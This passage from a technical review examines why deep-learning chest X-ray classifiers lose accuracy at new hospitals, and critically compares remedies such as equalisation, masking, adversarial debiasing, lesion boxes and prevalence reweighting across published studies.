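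For each category, Rafferty and Rajan chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on validation images from the training dataset. They used the same thresholds in the external tests because hospitals can rarely recalibrate a classifier before using it. In most external tests, sensitivity rose above 0.9 while specificity fell, sometimes almost to zero.

A shift in the scores can cause this even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose healthy patients score about 0.1, diseased patients about 0.6, and the threshold is 0.3. If a second hospital's images raise every score by 0.25, healthy patients score about 0.35 and the classifier flags everyone, but the AUROC does not change.

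A ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had a similar problem on PadChest. Its AUROC was 0.882, not far below its internal AUROC of 0.914, but its specificity was only 0.175. A new decision threshold could have made this network useful again, but not the DenseNet-161 in the table, which no longer ranked patients better than chance.

The same ResNet50 had an average sensitivity of 0.999 and an average specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR. It must therefore have labeled nearly every image as normal and also as showing all five diseases. It may have given every category a middling score because the images were unfamiliar, and those scores would exceed all six thresholds if the thresholds were low.

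In the paper's text, the two numbers for this network are reversed, with a sensitivity of 0.001 and a specificity of 0.999. The reported F1 score of 0.286 shows that the table is correct. A classifier that flags every image for all six categories is right once in six flags, so its precision is 1/6 and its sensitivity is 1:

F1 = 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.286

With a sensitivity of 0.001, the F1 score would be about 0.002.

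All 28 internal F1 scores are higher than the reported sensitivity and specificity imply if one label in six is positive. For the DenseNet-161 trained on MIMIC-CXR, this calculation matches the three external F1 scores but gives 0.527 for the internal test, where the paper reports 0.727. A different method of averaging might account for the gap, but part of the reported fall in F1 would then come from the averaging. AUROC is a safer basis for comparing internal and external performance.

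### The source classifier and the radiologists

The source classifier was also a DenseNet-161. Its F1 score was 0.993 overall, 1.000 for MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, 0.982 for ChestX-ray14 and 0.921 for CheXpert. The reported specificity for CheXpert implies that the network mistook 2.7% of the other datasets' images for CheXpert images, but it reportedly recognised at least 99.9% of the images from each of those datasets. This contradiction is too small to affect the main finding, which agrees with Dack and Dai's experiments on what a source classifier relies on.

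Rafferty and Rajan also asked two radiologists to check the labels of 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 per category. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. They agreed most often with "no finding" labels (75% to 85%) and much less often with labels for pneumonia (15% to 45%) and pneumothorax (20% to 40%).

At least one radiologist disputed the label of 141 images. The original report supported the radiologist in 125 of these cases, so most of the errors probably arose when software extracted the labels from the reports. Equal sampling gives rare diseases far more weight than they have in the full datasets, so the figures do not estimate the overall error rate. The two radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

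### Why a shared fingerprint cannot inflate these internal scores

Rafferty and Rajan trained each disease network on a single dataset. A fingerprint shared by every image in a dataset cannot help a network tell which patients in that dataset are ill, so the fingerprints that separate the four datasets cannot have inflated the internal scores.

Cues that vary within a dataset, such as chest drains or the type of X-ray machine, could have done so. In PadChest, images with and without a stored display window may differ in contrast, which would help a network if the two groups also differed in disease. Restricting the study to PA images probably removed most portable X-rays, one of the best-known cues, but Rafferty and Rajan did not test for the others.

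Their results suggest that age is one such cue. The DenseNet-161 trained on PadChest had an overall AUROC of 0.944 on its internal test, but its AUROC was 0.682 for patients under 40, 0.966 for those aged 40 to 64 and 0.824 for older patients, who made up 63% of the dataset. If disease becomes more common with age, a network that recognises a patient's age can correctly rank many pairs of patients from different age groups, just as recognising the hospital helped in the study by Zech and colleagues. This would raise the overall score above the scores within most groups. However, the youngest group's score is uncertain because the group is small, and age may remain a useful predictor at other hospitals.

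Rafferty and Rajan attribute the differences between groups to how well the training data represented each group. That does not explain the results by sex in PadChest, where women made up 53% of the patients but the AUROC was 0.913 for women and 0.958 for men.

### Other causes of the external losses

Processing differences could still have lowered the external scores through covariate shift, because equalisation gave the MIMIC-CXR images a contrast that images in other datasets may not have.

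A comparison of network designs partly supports this. Among the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, the two ConvNeXt networks had AUROCs of 0.708 and 0.741 on ChestX-ray14, while the other five scored between 0.475 and 0.505. ConvNeXt networks rescale their internal values using only the current image. The other designs use averages stored during training, which may work poorly for images with a different range of brightness. But on PadChest, ResNet50 and ResNet101 did much better than either ConvNeXt, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

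Labelling differences are a plausible explanation for low scores between some pairs of datasets, but a poor explanation for those between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The same software labelled both, and the radiologists found similar error rates in them, yet networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored only 0.498 to 0.582 on CheXpert.

Rafferty and Rajan had only 48 pneumothorax images from PadChest, but this adds little uncertainty to the average AUROC. If just ten of these images were in the test set, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC for pneumothorax would be about 0.09. Because pneumothorax is one of six categories, an error of that size would move the average by only about 0.015.

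Random variation between training runs could be much more important. The paper gives one score for each combination, without repeated runs or confidence intervals, and similar networks can score very differently. On PadChest, a ResNet101 trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUROC of 0.860, while a ResNeXt101, a variant of the same design, had 0.485. Networks trained on CheXpert ranged from 0.543 to 0.880 on the same images. These results show that the network, or luck in training it, can determine whether a classifier performs almost as well as it does on images from its training dataset or no better than chance, although Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the network.

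The high scores also help rule out a simple mistake in preparing the data. If one dataset had listed the categories in a different order, every network trained on the others would have failed on it, but at least one network trained on each of the other three datasets scored 0.86 or higher on PadChest. An error that affected only some training runs remains possible.

### Smaller losses on the same datasets

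Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on each of the same four datasets and tested it on the other three. They used eight labels and both frontal views. They shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels and applied the standard normalisation for networks pretrained on everyday photographs, but did nothing else to make the datasets look alike.

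Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, studied whether synthetic X-rays improve classifiers. For comparison, they trained a network on 66,000 real MIMIC-CXR images and tested it on PA images from other hospitals. This network was also a DenseNet-121, and it received central crops of 224 by 224 pixels.

In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, using seven labels. They rescaled and equalised every image with the Boston recipe. One of the five was ConvNeXt-B, which Rafferty and Rajan also used.

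The table gives the average AUROC of networks trained on MIMIC-CXR. The last row is for ConvNeXt-B pretrained on everyday photographs, with images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Study and network | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafferty and Rajan, DenseNet-161 | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| Rafferty and Rajan, ResNet101 | 0.872 | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.860 |
| Rafferty and Rajan, ConvNeXt-B | 0.760 | 0.582 | 0.741 | 0.700 |
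| Pooch and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | 0.828 | 0.763 | 0.801 | 0.823 |
| Moroianu and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.721 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B | – | 0.789 | 0.761 | – |

The studies used different labels and patients, so small differences between rows mean little. But the difference is large on CheXpert, where the two DenseNet-121 networks lost about 0.07 and the DenseNet-161 lost 0.38.

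The gap between internal and external scores can also reflect differences in case difficulty, because one dataset may contain easier cases than another. A better comparison keeps the test images the same and changes the training data. The next table shows how much lower a MIMIC-trained network scored than a network of the same design trained on the test dataset.

| Study and network | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
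|---|---|---|---|
| Rafferty and Rajan, DenseNet-161 | 0.347 | 0.443 | 0.454 |
| Rafferty and Rajan, ConvNeXt-B | 0.169 | 0.128 | 0.224 |
| Pooch and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B | 0.023 | 0.016 | – |

Pooch and colleagues used images from the same public datasets, which still carried traces of how each hospital had exported them. Yet training on MIMIC-CXR instead of the test dataset reduced performance by at most 0.042, so the processing done before release cannot by itself explain losses of 0.35 to 0.45.

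Networks trained on the other datasets did not always transfer as well. When Pooch and colleagues tested their networks on CheXpert, the one trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 0.122 lower than the one trained on CheXpert, and the one trained on PadChest scored 0.128 lower. They suggest that ChestX-ray14 and PadChest may represent other hospitals' patients less well, and note that PadChest has fewer examples of each finding.

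Pooch and colleagues also compared the distributions of pixel values, which were similar in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert but looked different in the other two datasets. Yet a network trained on MIMIC-CXR lost the most performance on CheXpert, even though the same software had labelled both datasets. If brightness and contrast were the main obstacle, the network should have transferred best to CheXpert. The result is evidence against a simple explanation based on overall brightness, although individual images can differ even when their datasets have similar distributions.

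The restriction to PA images does not explain the large losses either. Moroianu and colleagues also tested on PA images, and their network lost between 0.051 and 0.111 on the three datasets in the table and 0.131 on a fourth, from Vietnam.

Moroianu and colleagues also pretrained a network on 565,000 synthetic X-rays, made by an image generator trained on MIMIC-CXR, before training it on the real images. The AUROC rose by 0.026 on MIMIC-CXR but by 0.032 on CheXpert, 0.065 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.060 on PadChest. The network had still seen no X-rays from a second hospital. Part of the original network's drop in AUROC on the external datasets therefore came from how it had learned, and better training on one hospital's data could reduce that drop.

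The choice of network does not account for the spread. Using ConvNeXt-B, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.789 on CheXpert, while Rafferty and Rajan got 0.582. On ChestX-ray14, their results were close, at 0.761 and 0.741. Equalising all the images may have helped on CheXpert, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not train a version without it, and Pooch and colleagues had small losses without equalising images themselves. The other possible explanations are differences in training, in how each program prepared the images and in case selection. For example, Rafferty and Rajan removed some images from the more common categories to reduce imbalance, which changes the mix of easy and difficult cases. Retraining the same networks with several random seeds would show how much of the spread is due to chance.

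### Findings that transfer and findings that do not

An average can hide large differences between findings. Cohen and colleagues give the AUROCs of a network trained on NIH images in their slides for *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*.

| Finding | NIH, internal test | PadChest, external test |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 |
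| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 |

For three of the five findings, the network scored higher on PadChest, the Spanish dataset, than on images from the NIH, where its training data came from. Unreliable NIH labels could explain this for pneumonia, because a network cannot score well against labels that are often wrong, even if it detects the disease. PadChest may also contain more obvious cases. The lower score for "infiltration" on PadChest is unsurprising, because the term is vague and radiologists use it in different ways.

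These results led Cohen and colleagues to a larger study of 18 findings, with an ensemble of three networks for each dataset. To rule out badly placed thresholds as a cause of failure, they recalibrated every network on each test set. They found the threshold *t* that gave the largest difference between the true and false positive rates, then rescaled the scores so that *t* became 0.5:

new score = *x* / 2*t* if *x* ≤ *t*, and 1 − (1 − *x*) / 2(1 − *t*) otherwise

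With *t* = 0.8, for example, a score of 0.79 becomes 0.49 and counts as negative. The adjustment would correct the upward shift described earlier, in which a classifier flags every patient but still ranks them well. But it requires labelled images from the new hospital, so the results are better than a hospital would get without it.

Cardiomegaly, oedema and pleural effusion transferred best and infiltration worst. Predictions of infiltration were reversed between the NIH and PadChest data. For pneumonia, the network trained on NIH images did poorly on the other datasets, and networks trained on other datasets did poorly on NIH images but well elsewhere.

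Cohen and colleagues looked for differences in the meaning of labels by training one network with 90 outputs, one for each combination of five datasets and 18 findings. Each output had its own 1,024 weights for the features of an image. They then added a penalty that pushed the weights for the same finding to be similar across datasets. The weights for some findings, including mass, nodule and fibrosis, still differed. They interpret this as a sign that the datasets attach different labels to similar images. But the weights could also differ to compensate for differences in image processing, because the output for each dataset learned only from that dataset's images.

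Another experiment left one dataset out of the training data at a time. Networks trained on all the other datasets together did worse on the omitted dataset than a network trained on it alone. Cohen and colleagues infer that local training mostly teaches a network local labelling habits, and they advise against adapting a network to each hospital's data. Pooch and colleagues instead recommend fine-tuning on a small set of images from the machines the hospital will use. Local training helps patients if the networks did worse because the images differ, but if the labels differ, it may raise the score without improving the diagnosis. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because a network trained on local data learns from both the local images and the local labels.

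### The same X-rays with labels from different software

Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, measured the effect of labelling more directly. They took a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 259,361 images from the Veterans Affairs health system in Boston. The Veterans Affairs patients were outpatients, and 93% were men, whereas the training images came from hospital patients of both sexes.

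The researchers labelled the veterans' reports twice, once with CheXpert's rule-based software and once with CheXbert, a later program based on a language model. The images and the network's predictions stayed the same. The table shows the AUROC for six of the 14 labels and the average over all 14.

| Finding | MIMIC-CXR test set | Veterans, CheXpert labels | Veterans, CheXbert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
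| Pleural effusion | 0.894 | 0.920 | 0.927 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.813 | 0.868 | 0.898 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.793 | 0.753 | 0.862 |
| Pneumonia | 0.713 | 0.683 | 0.755 |
| Fracture | 0.714 | 0.619 | 0.622 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.727 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.781 | 0.742 | 0.775 |

With CheXpert labels, the network's average score was 0.039 lower on the veterans' data. Switching the labelling software to CheXbert raised the average score on that data by 0.033, almost as much as it had fallen. For cardiomegaly, the switch turned a loss of 0.040 into a gain of 0.069. A difference in labels alone can therefore change the score by as much as many reported external losses. The result does not prove that labelling caused the original loss, because CheXbert might also have raised the score on the MIMIC-CXR test set.

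Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that there was little domain shift except for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest. Their evidence for this is limited because their MIMIC-CXR test set had only 293 patients, and even the loss of 0.095 for fracture was not statistically significant. They also found that performance on the veterans' images fell for most labels from 2020 to 2022, which they suggest may be related to the pandemic. Performance can therefore fall over time within one health system, as well as when a model is moved between hospitals.

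The choice of test cases can even make models score higher on external data than on internal data. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition in classifying chest X-rays, models had a higher mean average precision on an external set of NIH images than on the internal PadChest test set. The NIH images were also much brighter, with an average grey level of 0.450 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.282. The organisers had enriched the small NIH set with likely cases, and radiologists had confirmed its labels. Average precision tends to rise with prevalence, so enrichment alone could raise the score even if the models recognised disease no better.

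## Attempts to remove source differences from the images or the model

Researchers have tried to remove source differences by processing the images, changing how the network trains, and choosing the training images more carefully. A good remedy raises accuracy at a new hospital, ideally because the network has stopped using those differences. A smaller gap between internal and external scores is weaker evidence that a remedy works, since lowering the internal score also narrows the gap.

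Of the six studies described in detail, four measured only how well the networks detected or located disease. The other two also checked whether a network still held the cue the researchers wanted to remove, but those cues were the X-ray view and the patient's race, not the image source. None of the six studies trained a classifier to identify the source of the processed images, so they cannot show how much source information remained.

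### Equalisation, lung segmentation and rib suppression

In *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization* (2022), Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues trained networks to detect lung nodules, small round growths that can be early cancer. The training data came from JSRT, a Japanese collection of 154 images with nodules and 93 without. They equalised every image, then tested combinations of three further steps: blacking out everything except the lungs (segmentation), cropping to the lungs, and using a second network to make the ribs fainter.

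They also removed difficult images. After each round of training, they discarded the nodule image the networks misclassified most often, until only 93 remained. The table shows the internal AUROC before and after.

| Steps added to equalisation | All images | Hardest nodule images removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 0.935 |
| Rib suppression | 0.704 | 0.926 |
| Segmentation | 0.726 | 0.881 |
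| Segmentation and rib suppression | 0.749 | 0.903 |
| Segmentation and cropping | 0.707 | 0.910 |
| All three | 0.742 | 0.905 |

Removing the hardest images raised the AUROC by at least 0.15, while the best combination of processing steps raised it by 0.07. Horry and colleagues interpret the lower score with segmentation (0.881 instead of 0.935) as a sign that the other networks had used shortcuts outside the lungs, but segmentation raised the score on the full set. Which images were discarded also depended on the network, so the scores in the last column come from different sets of images.

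The external test used 280 images from another collection, LIDC, minus four for which segmentation had failed. The network trained with all three steps classified 89% of them as showing a nodule. Every patient in this set had lung cancer, so the 89% is a sensitivity, and a classifier that flagged every image would have reached 100%. The specificity is unknown. According to the paper, the network trained on images that were only equalised did not generalise at all, but the extra steps may have raised the network's output scores on the new images without improving its ability to tell nodules from healthy lungs.

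Because they equalised every image, the experiment could not measure the effect of equalisation. *Full-resolution Lung Nodule Segmentation from Chest X-ray Images* (2023), a later study by the same group (Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues), included unprocessed images. The networks in this study had to mark where the nodule was. The table gives the share of nodules that each of three networks of different depths found in 140 JSRT images of 512 by 512 pixels.

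| Network | Unprocessed | Equalised | Segmented | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | 71.4% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 81.4% |
| 6 layers | 75.0% | 67.1% | 63.6% | 72.9% |
| 7 layers | 64.3% | 64.3% | 60.0% | 65.7% |

Equalisation helped one network, harmed another and made no difference to the third. The networks' false alarm rates also ranged from 4.6 to 9.8 per image, which makes small differences in sensitivity hard to interpret. In an external test on 60 NIH images, the proposed method found 77% of the nodules with 7.6 false alarms per image.

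The 2023 paper also reviews an earlier study that applied equalisation, lung segmentation and rib suppression to the same Japanese images. That study's networks detected 99% of the nodules in the internal test but only 45% and 50% at two Chinese hospitals. The comparison is not exact because the network design was different, but the same processing steps did not guarantee good results at other hospitals.

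Equalisation can change an image's histogram but cannot restore sharpness. Suppose two hospitals image the same rib edge, and one hospital's software blurs it slightly. These are the values of six neighbouring pixels, treated as a complete image:

| | Sharp edge | Blurred edge |
|---|---|---|
| Before equalisation | 60, 60, 60, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 60, 70, 90, 100, 100 |
| After equalisation | 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 | 0, 0, 64, 128, 255, 255 |

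The blurred edge still has two intermediate pixels, so an edge filter can still distinguish the hospitals. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a difference in blur alone created a harmful shortcut. Equalisation doesn't remove noise either, and can make it more visible by spreading out the most common grey levels.

### Standardising brightness and contrast

Singthongchai and Wangkhamhan (2025), in *Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model*, compared three ways of preparing images. One divided all pixel values by 255. The second was z-scoring with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset. The third, adaptive normalisation, cropped the edges of each image according to how brightness was distributed across its rows and columns, then applied

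*y* = 57.1 × (*x* − μ) / σ + 121.8

where μ and σ are the image's own mean and standard deviation. The two constants give every image roughly the same mean and spread as normal images in ChestX-ray14.

The method's "histogram standardization" z-scores each image, then applies the same multiplication and addition to all of them, so despite its name it does not change the shape of the histogram. Dack and Dai's networks identified the source of almost every image after this kind of z-scoring. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-Vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* likewise reports that linear transforms cannot correct the non-linear differences between manufacturers' images, and proposes a network that estimates a correction curve instead.

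Singthongchai and Wangkhamhan tested the three methods on 16,000 images each from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and on 5,863 children's X-rays. The table shows the F1 score with z-scoring, then with adaptive normalisation.

| Dataset | Small network | EfficientNet-B0 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62 |
| CheXpert | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.83, 0.82 |
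| MIMIC-CXR | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.60 |
| Children's X-rays | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.85, 0.89 |

Adaptive normalisation scored higher than z-scoring in two of the 12 comparisons, lower in four and the same in six. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage over z-scoring (*p* = 0.0078), which these scores do not support. Its test of the separate steps used MobileNetV2 on the children's X-rays, the combination of model and dataset with by far the largest gain. Cropping alone raised the F1 score from 0.85 to 0.86, and standardisation alone raised it to 0.88.

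The title refers to generalisation, but the researchers tested every network on images from the same dataset as its training images. The results therefore do not show whether adaptive normalisation helps at another hospital.

### Masking, cropping and local equalisation

In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect disease in 34,400 MIMIC-CXR images, one per patient, and tested them externally on CheXpert. They also measured whether a cue remained after preprocessing. The cue was the patient's race, which networks can detect from features spread across the whole image.

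They compared unprocessed images with images that had been masked, cropped or processed with CLAHE. Masking blacked out everything beyond a margin around the lungs, while cropping kept the whole rectangle that contained them. CLAHE equalises small tiles of the image separately, limits how much it can raise the contrast in each, and blends the results.

To test whether the disease networks still held information about race, they froze each network and trained a new output layer to predict race from its features. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs.

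| | Race, internal | Race, external | Disease, internal | Disease, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen conclude from the external results that cropping reduces the information about race while preserving diagnostic accuracy. But on the internal test, race was about as easy to predict after cropping as before, so the features had not lost that information. Sutariya and Petersen had reserved CheXpert for testing, so the output layer that predicted race must have been trained on Boston images. Its lower score at Stanford could mean that the features contained less information about race, or that the same features indicated race less reliably there. Training a new output layer on Stanford images would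 distinguish these explanations.

Masking lowered the external AUROC for disease by 0.046. It may have removed useful information outside the lungs, and it adds an artificial edge to every image. Sutariya and Petersen included cropping because it avoids that edge.

They also measured how much diagnostic performance differed between racial groups. On the external test, the average AUROC difference was 0.078 without processing, 0.068 with cropping and 0.079 with masking. Masking lowered the external race score most but did not narrow this gap, so making race harder to predict does not necessarily make a classifier fairer.

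The study did not test whether the source dataset was still identifiable. Masking probably wouldn't have hidden it, because Dack and Dai could still identify the dataset when only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels were visible.

### Redrawing images in a common style

Some researchers use a neural network to redraw images from different sources in a common style. This can change texture and contrast in ways that a single formula cannot, but it can also change how disease appears in the image.

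Suppose 40% of hospital A's patients and 10% of hospital B's are diseased, and a generator is trained only on unpaired images to make A's images indistinguishable from B's. A perfect result would have to match B's prevalence as well as its contrast, so the generator would have to erase the disease from three out of four diseased images. Translation in the other direction would add disease to healthy lungs. The GANs that DeGrave and colleagues trained on COVID-19 data did change the lungs, although this was part of their purpose. Balancing prevalence before training the generator would remove the need to add or erase disease, but the generator could still smooth away a faint nodule as if it were noise.

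One way to limit the risk of altering anatomy is to train on pairs of images with a known correct answer. Zarei, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Imaging-Guided Harmonization of Chest X-rays Using a Generative Adversarial Neural Network*, trained a GAN entirely on simulated X-rays to convert processed images into noise-free, unprocessed reference images. Because the patient is simulated, the computer can produce both versions of the same chest, and training can penalise any change in anatomy. The remaining risk is that real patients have abnormalities that the simulation lacks.

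Before redrawing the image, Liu, Zhu and colleagues convert each X-ray into binary values that compare the brightness of neighbouring pixels, to try to keep the anatomy and discard the texture of the X-ray machine. If the values record only which of two pixels is brighter, changes in contrast that preserve the order of the grey levels cannot affect them. However, they would also omit how much brighter a shadow is than the lung around it, which matters for faint disease.

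### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the images unchanged and penalises the network if the cue can be inferred from it. Janizek, DeGrave and two co-workers used it in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* so that a pneumonia classifier would not rely on the view (PA or AP). They trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, which had been labelled by the same software. In CheXpert, 3.9% of PA images and 2.1% of AP images were labelled as pneumonia, the reverse of the usual pattern.

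The method uses two networks. The classifier turns an image *x* into a pneumonia score *s*. The adversary, a small network with three hidden layers, receives only this score and tries to predict the view *v*. The adversary learns in the ordinary way, by minimising −log *p*(*v* | *s*). The classifier minimises

−log *p*(*y* | *x*) − λ × [−log *p*(*v* | *s*)]

where *y* is the pneumonia label. The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong diagnosis. The second subtracts the adversary's penalty, so the classifier benefits when the adversary does badly. The number λ sets how much this matters, and the researchers used 1.

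If the classifier gives a pneumonia image a pneumonia probability of 0.8, its disease penalty is 0.22. The classifier's total is this penalty minus the adversary's. If the adversary gives the correct view a probability of 0.9, its penalty is 0.11 and the classifier's total is 0.11. If the adversary gives the correct view a probability of only 0.5, its penalty is 0.69 and the classifier's total falls to −0.47. Training therefore favours scores from which the adversary can't predict the view better than chance. Scores that lead the adversary to predict the wrong view lower the total only briefly, because the adversary trains on the whole dataset again after every small update to the classifier.

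The researchers compared this method with three others. Matching removed AP images without pneumonia until pneumonia was equally common in both views. Instance weighting kept all the images but changed how often the training program drew each kind. The covariate method gave the last layer the view as an extra input, then replaced that input with its average value during the external test. The table shows the mean AUROC and standard deviation over three runs.

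| Method | Internal (CheXpert) | External (MIMIC-CXR) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.791 ± 0.016 | 0.703 ± 0.016 |
| Adversarial training | 0.747 ± 0.013 | 0.739 ± 0.001 |
| View as a covariate | 0.793 ± 0.008 | 0.715 ± 0.016 |
| Matching | 0.684 ± 0.036 | 0.689 ± 0.024 |
| Instance weighting | 0.685 ± 0.049 | 0.648 ± 0.038 |

Adversarial training had the best external result, 0.036 above standard training. Matching did slightly worse than standard training at the new hospital. It closed the gap between internal and external scores as well as adversarial training did, but only because its internal score was so low.

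Adversarial training also stopped the view from affecting the pneumonia score. After standard training, the adversary could predict the view from that score alone with fairly high accuracy, but after adversarial training it did no better than chance. The view was still easy to read from the network's last internal layer, however, where the researchers found that it varied in a different direction from disease. Anyone who reused those internal features for another diagnosis could bring the shortcut back.

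The cause of the external gain is less certain. The researchers had no view labels for MIMIC-CXR, so they could not check that the relation between view and pneumonia differed there. View is also a weak cue in CheXpert. At the reported rates, it would give an AUROC of only about 0.55 on its own, so the internal loss of 0.044 may come from removing some real signs of disease as well as the shortcut. When the researchers applied the method to age instead of view, the external AUROC was 0.695, no better than with standard training. They had expected this because they did not think the relation between age and pneumonia would change much between hospitals.

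All the training images in this experiment came from one hospital, so the source could not act as a shortcut. Robinson and co-workers, as described in Horry and colleagues' 2022 paper, penalised a COVID-19 detector for revealing the source dataset. The penalty improved the AUROC on held-out data by 13%, more than equalisation or lung segmentation did.

The penalty also causes errors whenever the source and the disease are correlated. In the earlier example, hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 400 at A and 100 at B are diseased. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those patients, so its output would contain information about the hospital. To remove that information, it must flag the same number at each hospital. If it flags 250 at each, it misses 150 diseased patients at A and raises 150 false alarms at B. When source and diagnosis coincide completely, as in some COVID-19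 datasets, no useful score can satisfy the penalty.

A milder version would compare only patients with the same diagnosis, so it would not penalise a perfect classifier. It would still need enough diseased and healthy patients from every source. It would also need a record of the cue, which public datasets often lack.

### Showing the network where the lesion is

Whole-image labels give a network no information about which part of the image matters. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether marking the lesions would help. Radiologists drew boxes around the signs of nine conditions in 34,501 X-rays from one institution. The researchers trained two networks on these images. CheXNet, a DenseNet-121, was trained only on labels for whether each condition was present, while CheXDet was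 also trained on the boxes.

The two networks did about equally well on the internal test when given at least 40% of the training data, but their external results differed. The table shows the AUROC for some of the findings and includes a version of CheXDet trained on a fifth of the images. The NIH labels came from a panel of radiologists.

| Finding and test set | CheXNet | CheXDet | CheXDet, 20% of images |
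|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture, NIH | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Fracture, PadChest | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Nodule, PadChest | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mass, PadChest | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Pneumonia, PadChest | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Cardiomegaly, PadChest | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Pleural effusion, PadChest | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

CheXNet had an internal AUROC of 0.93 for fracture but did little better than chance on either external dataset. CheXDet did much better on them, even when trained on a fifth of the images. The bounding boxes brought no benefit for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion, which affect large and predictable parts of the chest.

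The two networks also differed in design and image size. CheXDet received images of 768 by 768 pixels and CheXNet 512 by 512, and the larger images could help CheXDet detect small lesions such as fractures and nodules. Higher resolution alone should also have helped on the internal test, where the two did equally well, but CheXNet might have made up for its lower resolution there by using shortcuts. Training CheXDet's design on the same large images without boxes would show how much the boxes contributed.

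Luo and colleagues also compared how well the networks located disease. For cardiomegaly on NIH images, CheXDet scored 0.79 and CheXNet scored 0.08 (higher is better). They take such results as evidence that CheXNet relied on the wrong parts of the image. However, CheXNet was not trained to draw boxes, so the researchers derived them from its heatmaps and counted a box as correct only if it overlapped closely with the radiologist's. In their example, CheXNet's heatmap covered the left side of the heart, which is a reasonable place to look for enlargement. CheXNet's AUROC for cardiomegaly on PadChest was as high as CheXDet's.

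Luo and colleagues did not test whether either network could still identify an image's source. Boxes cannot exclude differences in contrast, sharpness or noise, because these also affect the pixels inside them. CheXDet still did worse on external images than on internal ones, and Luo and colleagues believe it too had learned shortcuts, though to a lesser degree. Drawing the boxes takes radiologists far more time than labelling whole images.

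Training CheXNet on a further 179,919 CheXpert images lowered its internal performance on four of the nine conditions. On PadChest, its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59 for masses but fell from 0.66 to 0.55 for nodules. The added images had labels extracted by software and came from older patients, so a source shortcut is only one possible reason.

### Balancing prevalence

If every source has the same disease prevalence, knowing the source alone no longer helps to predict the disease. The simplest way to equalize prevalence is to discard images, but this can mean losing many of them. To match pneumonia prevalence between the two views in CheXpert, Janizek and colleagues had to remove 77,117 images, about 40% of those without pneumonia.

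Weighting avoids this by making some images count more than others. For a patient with diagnosis *y* from source *S*, the weight is

P(*y*) / P(*y* | *S*)

In the example of hospitals A and B, a quarter of all patients are diseased. Prevalence at A is 40%, so diseased patients there get a weight of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625.

| | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |
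| A, healthy | 600 | 1.25 | 750 |
| B, diseased | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| B, healthy | 900 | 0.83 | 750 |

Both hospitals now have an effective prevalence of 25%. But B's 100 diseased patients count as 250 without adding new examples of the disease, so the network may memorise them. If B had only one diseased patient, that patient's image would get a weight of about 200.

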